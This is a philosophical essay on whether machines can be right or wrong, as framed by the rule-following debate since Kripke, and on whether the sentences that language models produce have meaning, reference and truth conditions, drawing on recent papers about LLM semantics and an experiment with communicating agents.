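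For example, if the partner's number is 2, the agent's context is 4 and the step is 3, the total is 9 and the correct choice is 0. An agent cannot see its partner's number, but at each step it can send one of six tokens or stay silent. The tokens have no meaning at the start of training, and sending one slightly reduces the reward.

Communication raised the agents' accuracy about their partner's number from 33 per cent (chance) to 91 per cent. No two of the ten pairs settled on the same code. When Wu and Xiao combined agents from different pairs, a token that had informed an agent's original partner could mislead its new one. Messages between these agents gave almost no benefit on average and did harm in 51 of 90 combinations.

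Each agent also received an echo of its last message, which the researchers replaced with a random token a quarter of the time. When they forced the echo to differ from the message sent, the probability that the agent would speak at the next step rose by 23 percentage points. The rise was practically zero in other agents, which they had trained on feedback tokens from a different game. In another version, both agents' tokens arrived unlabeled and in random order. Changing an agent's own token raised the probability by 24 points, compared with 7 points for changing its partner's, so the agents had largely learned to tell which message was theirs.

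Speaking again after a mismatch at step 2 made the partner's choices about 7.5 percentage points more accurate than silence did. The agents also responded less when a repair was less useful. In tests without other noise, the probability of speaking rose by 36 percentage points after a mismatch at step 1 but by less than 3 at step 3, when the partner usually knew the number already. But the habit was stronger in some pairs than others, and under ordinary noise only three of the ten pairs actively repeated themselves.

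Wu and Xiao point out that a thermometer cannot detect that its reading is wrong, and that a thermostat works towards a temperature a person has set. Their agents compare the echo with a message they chose themselves. This is more than Brandom's thermometer does, but an agent only detects that a message has gone wrong. It does not tell its partner that the partner has used the wrong token, and neither agent gives reasons. The reward that shaped their code came from the researchers. If both agents drifted to a new code together, neither would have grounds for calling the change a mistake.

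### When everyone makes the same mistake

A human community seems to be in the same position as the two agents if agreement settles what is correct. If everyone who works out a very long sum makes the same slip, their total is surely still wrong. If their agreement made it right, the community would be no better off than the man with the diary.

Kripke denied that the correct answer is, by definition, whatever nearly everyone would give. He saw that this would be a dispositional theory about a community instead of an individual, and would face some of the same objections. The sceptical solution describes only when people are entitled to say that someone means addition. It therefore does not imply that the wrong total is right, but it does not explain why that total is wrong. Pettit complains that, on Kripke's reading, saying that someone follows a rule is just approving of her for conforming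 to the community's habits.

Pettit holds that the majority's verdict usually doesn't make something correct, but is only evidence of what is correct. He makes an exception for matters of arbitrary convention, such as whether a telephone booth counts as a box. Even a whole generation can be wrong if its judgement is distorted by something that people discover only later. He cites a recent suggestion that earlier generations may have missed the colour violet because human eyes were less sensitive to it. Violet began to appear in paintings only from the 1860s.

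Pettit holds that a thing is red if and only if it would look red to competent observers in ideal conditions, where nothing interferes. He then has to say what counts as interference without assuming the right answer, which is the difficulty Kripke raised for individual dispositions. He answers that interference is whatever best explains a disagreement between people who are tracking the same property. This works well when people disagree, including when later generations disagree with earlier ones. It is less clear what he can say about an error that everyone shares and nobody would ever dispute. Such an error may be impossible about colour, but it is surely possible about a long sum.

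Brandom rejects the idea that the community as a whole has the final say. On his account, each speaker distinguishes between what other people are committed to and what is true, and she can apply this distinction to the majority too. Anyone's view can be challenged, including her own. Haugeland appeals to the things people are talking about. If a chess bishop is on a square it could not have reached, the position is illegal even if the players agree that it looks fine.

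Seo and Thorson (2022), in *Computation, Rule Following, and Ethics in AIs*, hold that a community can assess whether someone is following a rule, but they point out that people may not agree on which community that is when the rule is ethical. If a machine has to avoid violence, for example, somebody must decide whether restraining a person counts as violent, and different groups may answer differently.

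A machine that learns from people can inherit a mistake they all share. Floridi and his co-authors say that a language model hallucinates when it asserts something that an idealised person could not have drawn from reliable human sources. They accept that a statement can pass this test and still be false if the human sources were wrong. A model trained on the physics of 1883 might have repeated Hertz's false conclusion about cathode rays without hallucinating by their definition.

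These replies make the strong claim harder to defend. If a whole community can be wrong about a sum or a colour, its agreement does not make an answer correct. The community still matters, because its members teach one another what to aim at and help one another notice mistakes. But a machine that could learn what to aim at and notice its mistakes in some other way would not obviously need to belong to a community. A defender of the strong claim could say that only members of a community can have the idea of being right. Davidson believed something like this about the concept of objective truth, but he admitted he did not know how to show that communication was the only way to acquire it.

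## Whether the argument applies equally to human beings

When a child answers a sum, light from the page reaches her eyes, neurons excite or inhibit one another, and muscles move her pencil. Each step has causes, just as each step in a calculator does. If a calculator's answers are neither right nor wrong because its construction produces them, then the child's answers are neither right nor wrong either, because the structure of her brain produces them. By the same reasoning, nobody has ever been right or wrong about anything. This is the parity objection, and anyone who defends the strong claim has to answer it.

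Chance in the brain does not exempt human beings from the argument. If neurons fire partly at random, the brain's structure and chance together produce a child's answer, but neither determines what the answer should have been. Machines can also involve chance, as when a program uses it to pick a language model's next word.

An immaterial mind would not exempt humans from the argument either, because Kripke's sceptic considers mental facts as well as physical ones. If a soul did the child's sums by laws of its own, the sceptic could still ask why that should amount to meaning plus rather than quus.

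The weak claim survives the comparison. If we replace "machine" with "brain" in the four steps that lead to it, the conclusion is that nothing in a brain's workings, taken alone, makes a person's answers right or wrong. Many philosophers accept this about people, since a person's standard of correctness may come from her history or from the people around her. The strong claim is in more trouble, because its defenders face a dilemma:

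- If their argument relies only on features that brains share with machines, it implies that no one is ever right or wrong, including the person who asserts the strong claim.
- If their argument relies on something else, they have to show that people have it and that no machine ever could. The fact that a machine's construction determines its outputs then plays no part in the argument.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why it is hard to maintain that nobody is ever right or wrong and that we keep the words because they are useful. A useful practice of saying what people mean would need a norm of its own, such as that we should say Jones means addition only if his answers mostly agree with ours. People can comply with that norm or violate it, but someone who holds this view has already denied that anyone ever complies with a norm.

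The same encyclopedia quotes a 1990 remark by Paul Boghossian that comes close to the parity objection. He argued that Kripke's sceptical arguments threaten thoughts as much as words because they rely on features of content and assume nothing about what has it. They therefore "would apply to anything said to possess content, whether it was mental or not". Boghossian was comparing thoughts with language, but if he is right, these arguments cannot by themselves distinguish people from machines either.

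### One event with two descriptions

Most philosophers would say that the child can be wrong even though her answer has causes, because the same event can be described both causally and normatively. Suppose she adds 38 and 25 on paper and writes 53. A neuroscientist with perfect instruments could trace what happened in her visual cortex when she saw the 8 and the 5, how the activity that stored the carried 1 died away, and which signals reached her hand. This account might explain every movement of the pencil without using the word "wrong". When her teacher says that she forgot to carry and got the sum wrong, the teacher is describing the same event, but is comparing the child's answer with what addition requires rather than identifying a cause that the neuroscientist missed.

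This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the child could not have made a mistake because she was bound to write 53, but it applies equally to machines. An engineer can explain every voltage in the 8-bit adder that gives 44 for 200 + 100, and a warehouse manager can still say that the total is wrong. If the child can make a mistake even though her answer has a complete causal explanation, so can the adder.

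A defender of the strong claim who wants to exclude machines has to explain why the normative description is true of the child herself but true of the adder only in a borrowed sense. The two cases do seem to differ. The adder's 44 is wrong for the manager but right for the engineer who wants the position of a wheel. The child's 53 is the wrong answer to her sum whoever reads it, because she was trying to add, and that remains true even if a reader finds another use for the number.

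However, this difference comes from whatever makes it true that the child was trying to add, not from her having two descriptions, since the adder also has two. What makes it true could be how she learned arithmetic, what she would do if someone questioned her answer, or what she does with the result. These are facts about her history, abilities and surroundings, and a more elaborate machine might resemble her in all of them.

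### People and their brains

Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker, who wrote a long commentary on the *Investigations* and published a book against Kripke's reading in 1984, hold that people follow rules and brains do not. A child needs a brain to add, but the child does the adding, just as she, and not her stomach, eats lunch. In 2003 Hacker and the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett gave the name "mereological fallacy" to the mistake of ascribing to a part of a creature what makes sense only for the whole. On this view, the parity objection starts from a bad comparison, because neurons don't do arithmetic and so a description of them contains no mistakes in arithmetic.

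Baker and Hacker are right that when a child gets a sum wrong, the mistake is hers and not her brain's. But if her brain corresponds to a circuit, she corresponds to the whole machine, including its sensors, its memory and everything it does. Perhaps a robot that counts crates adds, even though the adder inside it never does. The principle that parts do not follow rules leaves open which wholes do. Answering "persons" would be circular if it meant human beings, and Wittgenstein's remark about human beings and things like them does not settle the question either.

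Baker and Hacker also say that a person who follows a rule can use it as a standard. She can cite it to explain or justify what she did, check her work against it and teach it to someone else. A pocket calculator can do none of this. But these are abilities, and they overlap with the conditions for taking part in a shared practice. To exclude every possible machine, one would have to add that only a living or conscious creature could have these abilities.

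Wright (2007), in *Rule-Following Without Reasons*, makes a remark that could serve as this extra premise. People learn rules from explanations and training, then apply them to new cases in the same way as one another. Wright says that "no doubt" only "conscious, thinking, intentional beings" could sustain this connection between training and practice, but he gives no argument for this. As a premise for the strong claim, it would be partly circular, because whether a machine can have intentional states is part of the dispute. Requiring consciousness is not circular, but it needs a reason, and Wright makes one harder to find when he says that, to put it "dangerously", we need have nothing in mind when we follow rules. If the child can continue a series correctly with nothing in mind, it is unclear what her being conscious contributes to the correctness of her answer.

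Hannah Ginsborg's account of meaning suggests a possible difference between people and machines. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks that people mean something by a word if they are disposed to use it in certain ways and take those uses to be appropriate. They need not first grasp a rule that makes those uses appropriate. For example, a child who continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10 may take 10 to be what fits, even if she cannot state the rule "add 2". A calculator presumably doesn't take the number it displays to be appropriate.

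Critics reply that a pattern of appropriate uses is as open to a quus-like interpretation as a pattern of actual uses. Even if Ginsborg can answer them, her condition excludes all machines only if no machine could take its own outputs to be appropriate. She explains meaning in terms of appropriateness but does not explain appropriateness in other terms, so her account gives no independent way to show that no machine could do this.

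### McDowell's refusal to dig below the norms

In "Wittgenstein on Following a Rule" (1984), John McDowell objects to a demand behind much of this debate, that philosophers build meaning out of behaviour and inner episodes described without words such as "correct" or "means". Those who try find that they cannot recover correctness, and either propose another theory or despair of meaning altogether. McDowell thinks it is a mistake to look for correctness in descriptions that exclude it from the start.

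McDowell traces the demand to the assumption that whatever a person has in mind must be interpreted before anything can accord or conflict with it. The sceptic relies on this assumption whenever he reinterprets an answer, and McDowell denies it. Someone who grew up with signposts sees which way a signpost points without first choosing an interpretation. In section 198 of the *Investigations*, an imaginary opponent objects that training establishes only a causal connection between the signpost and the walker's turn. Wittgenstein answers that a person goes by a signpost only where there is an established custom of using signposts.

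If McDowell is right, a description of the child's neurons gives us no reason to deny that her arithmetic can be right or wrong. But his reply also removes a common reason for denying this of machines, which is that we find only voltages or the multiplication of numbers inside them. That describes a machine at the same level as a description of the child's neurons, which also leaves out her mistake.

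McDowell can still distinguish the child from a calculator by saying that she has learned a custom and the calculator has not, so only she has a normative description in her own right. This seems true of ordinary calculators, but it is a difference in history and surroundings. The distinction is harder to apply to a machine that has been trained, because the training that matters to McDowell is training in a custom, and we cannot fully describe a custom without words such as "correct". A record of how a network's weights changed therefore cannot show whether it learned one. We would have to look at how its words and actions fit in with those of people who have the custom. To establish the strong claim, McDowell would need a further argument that no machine could ever fit in.

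McDowell holds that meaning requires a communal practice. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, asks what this requirement could rest on and finds no helpful answer in McDowell's paper. If correctness simply consisted in agreeing with other people, it would be obvious why a speaker needed them, but McDowell rejects that account, rightly in Boghossian's view, and declines to offer another. Anyone who excludes machines because they belong to no community also needs to explain why meaning requires one.

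### Whether facts about meaning are irreducible

Boghossian's own response to Kripke is that facts about meaning may be real without being facts of any other kind. He accepts much of the sceptic's case but says it shows only that we cannot reduce meaning to facts about behaviour, dispositions and experiences. To conclude that there is no meaning, the sceptic would also have to show either that only naturalistic properties are real or that there is something impossible about meaning itself. Kripke considered the idea that meaning addition by "plus" is a primitive state, but called it "desperate" because the state would be mysterious. Boghossian replies that finding a state mysterious is not an argument that it doesn't exist.

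One of Boghossian's arguments against reduction concerns a man called Neil, who sees a currawong and takes it for a magpie. Neil may believe that magpies look like that, that magpies are the only birds nearby, or that the Pope is always right and has said this bird is a magpie. A dispositional theory has to describe, without mentioning beliefs or meanings, ideal conditions in which Neil has no beliefs of this sort. Infinitely many sets of beliefs could mislead him, and Boghossian thinks that nobody could exclude them all without already having a reductive theory of belief.

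This argument depends on how beliefs influence one another, not on what Neil is made of. It does not apply to a thermostat, which has no background beliefs that could mislead it. A machine whose judgements depended on one another as Neil's do would resist reduction as much as he does. Boghossian's argument therefore distinguishes between simple and complicated systems and gives no reason to deny content to a complicated machine.

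Boghossian also holds that thoughts are irreducible and that words get their meaning from thoughts through a complex process. A defender of the strong claim could use this to argue that a machine's sentences have only borrowed meaning, but would need the separate premise that machines do not think, which the irreducibility of thought does not support. In 2015 Boghossian still held that facts about content resist naturalistic reduction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he went further and argued that if facts about meaning are determinate, they do not even supervene on other facts, which implies that meanings could differ even if nothing else did. If so, a complete physical description of a machine, its history and its surroundings would not entail either that the machine means something by "+" or that it means nothing, and the same would hold for a person.

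A defender could say that the irreducible facts about meaning are facts about human beings and never about machines. This would be a difference in principle between the two, and it is consistent with Boghossian's view. But the claim would need its own justification, and it is hard to see what that could be if meaning cannot be explained in other terms.

Dretske argues that computers do not add, because what their symbols mean does not help explain what they do. Irreducibility also weakens this argument. Boghossian regards a similar problem about people as the greatest difficulty for his own view. Suppose Neil reaches for his glass partly because he believes that there is wine in it. If the content of this belief is irreducible and yet helps to move his arm, physics would seem to be incomplete, which Boghossian finds implausible. Dretske's answer for animals that learn was reductive, so a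 philosopher who gives up on reduction can't use it for people, and therefore can't easily object that meaning explains nothing in machines.

Wright has defended more than one view. In 1989 he proposed that what a person means or intends depends on her best judgement about it, which is the judgement she would make in ideal conditions. Her judgement settles the matter rather than tracking an independent fact, much as the judgement of the right people might settle what is fashionable. Boghossian objects that the judgement must already have content, so judgements cannot give every state its content. Wright's proposal would exclude a pocket calculator, which makes no judgements about what it means. A language model can write "By '+' I mean addition", but the proposal takes judgement for granted, so it leaves open whether this sentence expresses one.

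By 2007, Wright was asking whether correctness needs any such explanation. He reads Wittgenstein as rejecting two accounts of what a rule requires. The first is that it requires whatever people agree on, which fails because a whole community can be wrong. The second is that its requirements are fixed in advance, like rails, which fails because nobody could explain how we keep to them. Wittgenstein offers no third account and seems to think we need none once we have cleared away the misunderstandings. If this is acceptable for people, we cannot dismiss the idea that a machine is right or wrong merely because we cannot say what its correctness consists in. A follower of Wittgenstein could reply that we have a practice of holding people to rules but no comparable practice for machines, although practices can change.

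According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wright concludes that nothing really guides us in basic cases of following a rule, such as using the word "red". This conclusion brings people closer to machines. Wright starts from the idea that following a rule has the form of an inference. For example, a driver knows that she must stop at a red light, sees that this light is red, and stops. The rule for using the word "red" is to apply it to red things. To infer anything from this rule, she would first have to judge that the thing in front of her is red, so she would need the concept before she learned the word. Wright thinks Wittgenstein refuted this picture of language learning.

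People often argue that machines don't follow rules because they respond to an input without consulting any rule. If Wright's conclusion is true, people also respond without consulting a rule when they call a tomato red, and they can still be wrong about its colour. A defender of the strong claim would have to rely on cases like that of the driver, who can give the colour of the light as her reason for stopping, and show that no machine could ever act for a reason in that way.

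## Whether a language model's sentences have truth conditions

A photocopier never acts for a reason. But if someone copies a page on which an author has written that the Danube flows into the Baltic, the copy will contain a false sentence. Apparently, then, a sentence can have truth conditions even if the machine that printed it follows no rules. When a language model prints "The Danube flows into the Baltic", three questions are easy to confuse:

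- Does the sentence mean something in English?
- Does this output of it say something?
- Does the model assert it?

An English sentence has a meaning by the conventions of English, whether or not anybody uses it. It is harder to decide whether a particular output of a language model says anything. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, adapt an example of Putnam's in which ants happen to leave a trail in the sand shaped like "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", while Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same words. Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, because it was Kurt Gödel who proved arithmetic incomplete. The ants' trail only resembles the sentence and says nothing. A photocopy of Luke's message would say what the message says, but the photocopier would not have asserted it.

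The strong claim is mostly about assertion and belief. But if a model's outputs are like the ants' trail, the model has nothing to assert, and readers who call its answers false are mistaken.

### The argument from intentions

In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller defined meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate. According to Lederman and Mahowald's *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), Bender and Koller argued that a language model cannot learn this relation, partly because it has no perceptual contact with the things people talk about. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) replied that they had assumed rather than shown that reference is the key to meaning. On its account, meaning comes from the relations among concepts, which a model could learn from text.

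The rival account works best for words like "and", which do not name anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, object that even for such words the relations are not enough for meaning. A model may use "and" just as the rules of logic require, but an electrical panel can have the same structure without meaning anything by it.

Their own argument does not depend on contact with things. It has two premises: an output has a literal meaning only if its producer has certain intentions, and language models cannot have them. They support the first with examples in which the same words could say different things:

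- Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she has said something false, although her listeners could easily give her words a true reading.
- "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." The glasses seem to be on Maya, until we learn that Sita can see distant things only with her red glasses on.
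- "Malik is quite tall" is true if Sita means that Malik, who is five and measures 130 cm, is tall for his age. It is false if she means that he is tall for a human being.

In each case, they think, only the speaker's intention determines what she has said. (For the last example, they take the average height of five-year-old boys from ChatGPT. On their own view ChatGPT's reply meant nothing, and they supplied its meaning themselves.)

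They then extend the point to all words. Marks and sounds mean nothing in themselves, and a string could mean something in infinitely many possible languages. Even among actual languages, "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and footwear in Canadian English. An intention has to connect the speaker with one set of conventions rather than another.

Few speakers think about conventions, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only implicit intentions. Sita has one concept for the animal called a bat and another for the equipment. If her thought about the animal leads her to say "bat", that connection is her implicit intention, even if she can't describe it.

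They deny that language models have even this much. When Sita tells someone how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she interprets the question, remembers facts about the subway and chooses words to express them. A model only computes which piece of text is likely to come next. If it has any implicit beliefs, they are about which pieces tend to occur together.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that readers supply the meaning by pretending that a competent speaker produced the text. They call this "ersatz meaning" and think it is often useful. For example, if someone asks whether any mammals can fly and a model replies that a bat is a mammal and can fly, it makes sense to take "bat" as the animal, because that reading is more likely to teach the reader something. But on their view, a reader who took it as a baseball bat would not be misunderstanding the reply, because the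 reply has no meaning of its own.

### Slips of the tongue and other accidents

People sometimes say things they did not intend to. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, by Matthew Stone and Una Stojnić, describes a speaker who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "rats" by accident. Her statement is false and would lose her the point in a quiz. In another example, a doctor writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to his child but sends it to a nurse, who tests a patient at four. The nurse can fairly say that she followed the instruction she received.

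These cases show that a speaker's words can mean something other than what she intended, but not that words could have a meaning without any intentions at all, since both speakers were trying to say something in English. So Stone and Stojnić also offer an account of what makes a sound or mark a particular word. Psychologists who study speech think that a concept activates several related words in memory and that the most active one normally determines what the speaker says. If that word is "rats" rather than "cats", she has used the word "rats", with its ordinary meaning, whatever she intended.

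Stone and Stojnić's account agrees with Hattiangadi and Schoubye's about Sita, because her "bat" came from the word for the animal. The two theories are closer than their titles suggest. Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain an implicit intention as a connection between an internal representation and what the speaker says, while Stone and Stojnić appeal to the internal item that the speaker selected. The theories disagree about slips, such as when a speaker thinking about cats selects the word "rats". The quiz's verdict on such slips supports Stone and Stojnić.

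Stone and Stojnić also deny that intentions determine what pronouns refer to. They cite the sentence "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her". Listeners reportedly take "her" to refer to Reagan and hear a mistake, even though Thatcher would make better sense. Stone and Stojnić infer that in parallel clauses, a rule of English links a pronoun in the second clause to whatever occupies the same position in the first. But many sentences, such as the one about the red glasses, have two acceptable readings, each with its own grammatical links. Something must still determine which reading a particular utterance has, and the obvious candidate is again the process that produced it.

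The example of "tall" is weaker as an argument about chatbots. Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow that an output can take its comparison class from the user's prompt, and chatbots nearly always reply to a prompt. If a user asks how Malik's height compares with his classmates', those classmates are the comparison class for the reply "quite tall". And even if some outputs containing "tall" or "she" lack definite truth conditions, that would not show that "The Danube flows into the Baltic" lacks them, because it contains no such words.

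If Stone and Stojnić are right, a model's output doesn't need an intention in the ordinary sense, but it still needs suitable internal causes. The argument then depends on what happens inside the model.

### What happens to the vector for "bat"

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up each token's input vector in a table. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that the token "bat" gets the same input vector whether the text is about mammals or cricket. They infer that no state involving this vector could make the model's "bat" mean the animal rather than the cricket bat, or vice versa.

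They are right about the input vector, but it is only the starting point. In each later layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from other tokens in the text. In simplified form:

new vector = old vector + weighted sum of vectors from the context

Suppose each word's vector had only two numbers, the first for association with animals and the second for association with sport. "Bat" starts as (1, 1), "cave" as (2, 0) and "wicket" as (0, 2), and the layer adds half of the context word's vector to the vector for "bat". After "cave", the vector for "bat" becomes (2, 1), and after "wicket" it becomes (1, 2). Real vectors have thousands of numbers without such convenient labels, but they also change with context.

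Training encourages a language model to separate the different senses of a word. Stone and Stojnić give the example of "racket". Some occurrences of the word help a model predict "tennis" and "serve", while others help it predict "din" and "banging", so the model predicts better if its vectors for the two kinds of occurrence move apart. Stone and Stojnić report strong evidence that trained models do separate word senses this way.

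A model computes the next token from the vectors of the text so far, so the input vector for "bat" is also not what makes it print "bat". In the exchange about flying mammals, the state that leads to "bat" comes from the user's question and the first words of the answer, including "mammals" and "fly", so it is quite different from the state that would lead to "bat" in a report on a cricket match.

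The same reply applies to Hattiangadi and Schoubye's example of the name "Muhammad". They suggest that if a famous boxer were the main source of a model's vector for the name, the name would refer to the boxer even when the model told another Muhammad his credit score. This would follow only if the model used the same vector for everyone called Muhammad.

They also object that tokens are often not units of meaning. But listeners face a similar problem, because speech has few gaps between words. Stone and Stojnić note that the same stream of sound can be "I want a racket" or "I want to rack it". For both tokens and speech, the important question is whether later processing recovers the words.

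Another objection is that models choose tokens partly at random, so the same question may get inconsistent answers. This distinguishes a model from Sita, who chooses among different ways of saying the same thing. But a sentence chosen at random still has a meaning. If a receptionist draws one of two cards at random, "The doctor is in" or "The doctor is out", and hangs it on the door, the card may well be false.

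None of this shows that a model's state is about flying mammals, because a network could separate two uses of "bat" merely as two patterns in text. Coelho Mollo and Millière call the question of whether a model's internal states refer to things in the world the vector grounding problem. But the sentence might still be about flying mammals if something other than the model's state gives the word its meaning.

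### Words with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen introduce externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends on facts outside the speaker's mind, with the example of Luke, who sends a message repeating a false sentence about Peano. That sentence was the entire text of a short article, and Luke had never heard of Peano before reading it. Everything substantial that he believes about Peano is really true of Gödel. Luke has still said something false about Peano rather than something true about Gödel, because he took the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano himself.

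A model trained on the same article has also been given a name with that history. Bender and Koller described the input as mere form, and you can't tell from the form of "Peano" whom it names. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the input has a history even if the model has no access to it, just as Luke's word has a history that he is wrong about. They think the main question is whether the model belongs to the linguistic community, and they do not claim to have settled it.

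To show how little contact with the world reference may require, Mandelkern and Linzen imagine Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only link to the outside is a screen that he controls with his brainwaves, and he gradually learns to exchange messages on it. If Izzy writes that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, they expect most people to accept that he is writing about Peano.

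Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept externalism but think that borrowing a word still requires an intention. They rely on Kripke, who said that someone who learns a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person she heard it from. If she hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to her pet aardvark, she is not using it to refer to the emperor. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) similarly notes that, for Putnam, sharing in a community's words requires the ability to have certain intentions.

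In *Babbling stochastic parrots?* (2025), Steffen Koch defends a Kripkean argument that does not require the model to have intentions. People can use a name as they found it or give it to something else, such as an aardvark, so they need an intention to keep its reference the same. According to Koch, a model's words keep their reference because its designers built it to go on using them as its training texts do.

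Mitchell Green thinks Koch's appeal to Kripke is unnecessary. Green argues that a person can utter the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" without knowing what it means, and "mbwa" will still refer to dogs provided that she is sensitive to the grammar of what she utters. Since models have learned grammar, Green concludes, their words should keep their meanings too. Koch replies in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* that the speaker must also intend to produce a sentence of Swahili. A competent English speaker who coughs and happens to make the sound "go" has not used the word "go". Koch's point about the cough is reasonable, but Green could exclude the cough without mentioning intentions, because coughing is not sensitive to grammar.

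*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that a model's names belong to human communication chains, but holds that the model's outputs can still have meaning and truth-value because of the intentions behind its design. This extends the designer-and-user view from calculators to sentences. Lederman and Mahowald raise the difficulty that two teams might build the same model for different purposes, one to measure the probabilities of sentences and the other to chat. It would be odd if only the second team's model produced meaningful text.

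In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Cappelen and Dever try to explain reference without appealing to intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye quote them as saying that a system can denote the "dominant causal source" of a set of information it received in training. If most of what a model received under the name "Peano" came from Peano, its "Peano" refers to him, even if some of the information is false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that most effects do not represent their causes. This shows that having a causal source is not sufficient for representation, but the words in the training text differ from most effects because people had already used them to refer to things.

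### Meaning passed on, as by a photocopier

If meaning can pass from one text to another, a model may not need to belong to the community. Lederman and Mahowald imagine a page from a biography of Shakespeare blowing into a malfunctioning photocopier. The copy still says that he was born in 1564, although nobody intended to make it. They call its meaning derivative because it depends on the meaning of the original. Hattiangadi and Schoubye read Jessica Pepp's *Reference without intentions in large language models* (2025) as defending a similar view.

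Language models mostly produce sentences that nobody has written before, so Lederman and Mahowald need more than copying to explain how those sentences could have meaning. They begin with a program that picks single words at random from a body of text. Each word could keep its meaning, as a photocopied word does. But if the program happened to produce "Shakespeare wrote plays", the words would not form a meaningful sentence, because nothing in the process joined them together.

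Next, Lederman and Mahowald imagine a program that copies a sentence but replaces the names in it with others. It might turn a sentence about Shakespeare into "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The new sentence is false, but it is meaningful because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original. Grammar alone does not make a sentence meaningful, though, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but makes no sense. Lederman and Mahowald therefore propose that a model's outputs are meaningful if its words come from meaningful text and the model is causally sensitive to whether text is intelligible. As a rough test of this sensitivity, they suggest that models trained on intelligible text produce intelligible text, and that models trained on gibberish would produce gibberish.

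Names that a model invents are a harder case. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a name for that person and state true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who served on the Committee of Public Safety during the Reign of Terror and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but presumably no training text had used it for him. Lederman and Mahowald think the simplest explanation may be that the model intended to refer to him. On an interpretationist theory of mind, that would be evidence that the model has intentions.

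Stone and Stojnić reply with a friend who plays the same game but is unsure of his French history. He means to describe Paul Barras but lists facts about Robespierre. They judge that his text is about Robespierre anyway, so the facts he lists, not his intention, determine whom the name refers to. But people might also say that the friend was talking about Barras and got everything wrong, in which case the example does not show that intentions are irrelevant to new names. The problem would then remain for "Marion Starlight" but not for "Danube", an old name.

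### English*, with the same texts and different meanings

Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that models are sensitive to intelligibility. They imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the grammar of English but wildly different meanings, and that has written exactly the same texts as English speakers. A model trained on these texts would receive the same numbers as a model trained on the English ones, end up with the same weights and give the same replies. They conclude that a model responds to the statistics of the text, not to whether anyone can understand it.

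People who mean different things by their words can write the same texts. Suppose English* has the same words as English, but some of them have different meanings. If the only difference were that "Black Sea" meant the Baltic, every atlas in English* would contain errors, and somebody would correct them. But several meanings can change together so that the differences cancel out. Suppose "Danube" names the Volga and "Volga" names the Danube. Call these two rivers partners, and let everything else be its own partner. Suppose also that "flows into" applies to a river and a sea when the river's partner flows into that sea. In English*, "The Danube flows into the Black Sea" then means that the Volga's partner, the Danube, flows into the Black Sea, which is true. If we reinterpret all other verbs and adjectives in the same way, every sentence is true in English* exactly when it is true in English.

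So the case is possible, and it shows that a model's weights do not determine which language its outputs belong to. This supports the weak claim, but it does not show that the outputs belong to no language. A photocopier would also treat a page of English and an identical page of English* the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies are meaningful because they preserve the meaning of the original, so they cannot require a machine to respond to meaning as distinct from marks.

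One could reply that a model, unlike a photocopier, writes new sentences and so might not preserve meaning. But English* has the same grammar as English, so a new sentence that a model builds from old words in familiar constructions will have a meaning in whichever language the words came from.

If the argument is meant to work without the premise about intentions, it also threatens human speakers. Children learn some words by seeing what people point at, and a child who heard "Danube" on the banks of the Volga would have different experiences from one who heard it in Vienna. But people learn many words only from other words. Suppose English* speakers use "Peano" for a different mathematician, and a second Luke among them reads the same article. The two Lukes could have identical brains and still be writing about different people. Izzy, who has learned every word from a screen, would be in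 this position with his whole vocabulary.

Even seeing and touching things does not always determine what a word refers to. Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets could have had the same experiences and beliefs, but their word "water" referred to different liquids. Few philosophers conclude that the word was meaningless on either planet.

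Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that the Lukes differ from a model because each intends to use "Peano" as others do. But both Lukes have the same intention, so it cannot explain why their words refer to different men. The different histories of their communities explain that, and the intention can only connect each Luke with his own community. The English* case therefore doesn't settle whether only an intention can make this connection, which Koch and Green also left unsettled.

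### False, a lie or neither

Suppose the connection does hold, and "The Danube flows into the Baltic" is false when a model prints it. The sentence could be false even if the model has not asserted anything, just as a photocopied sentence can be false although the photocopier asserts nothing. Stone and Stojnić insist on this distinction and compare a chatbot with a chess program, whose outputs count as chess moves even though the program does not intentionally follow the rules. On their view, the words on the screen have their ordinary meaning, and whether the chatbot means anything by them is a separate question.

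*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) sets out one familiar reason to deny that chatbots assert things, namely that assertion, by definition, involves belief, decision and intention.

The paper suggests that if models lack these states, one can call what they do "quasi-assertion". The definition alone does not show that quasi-assertion passes on knowledge differently from assertion. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* quotes the example of an airport announcement, which a member of staff or a computer might make over the same loudspeaker in the same words. A passenger can learn equally well from either that her gate has changed.

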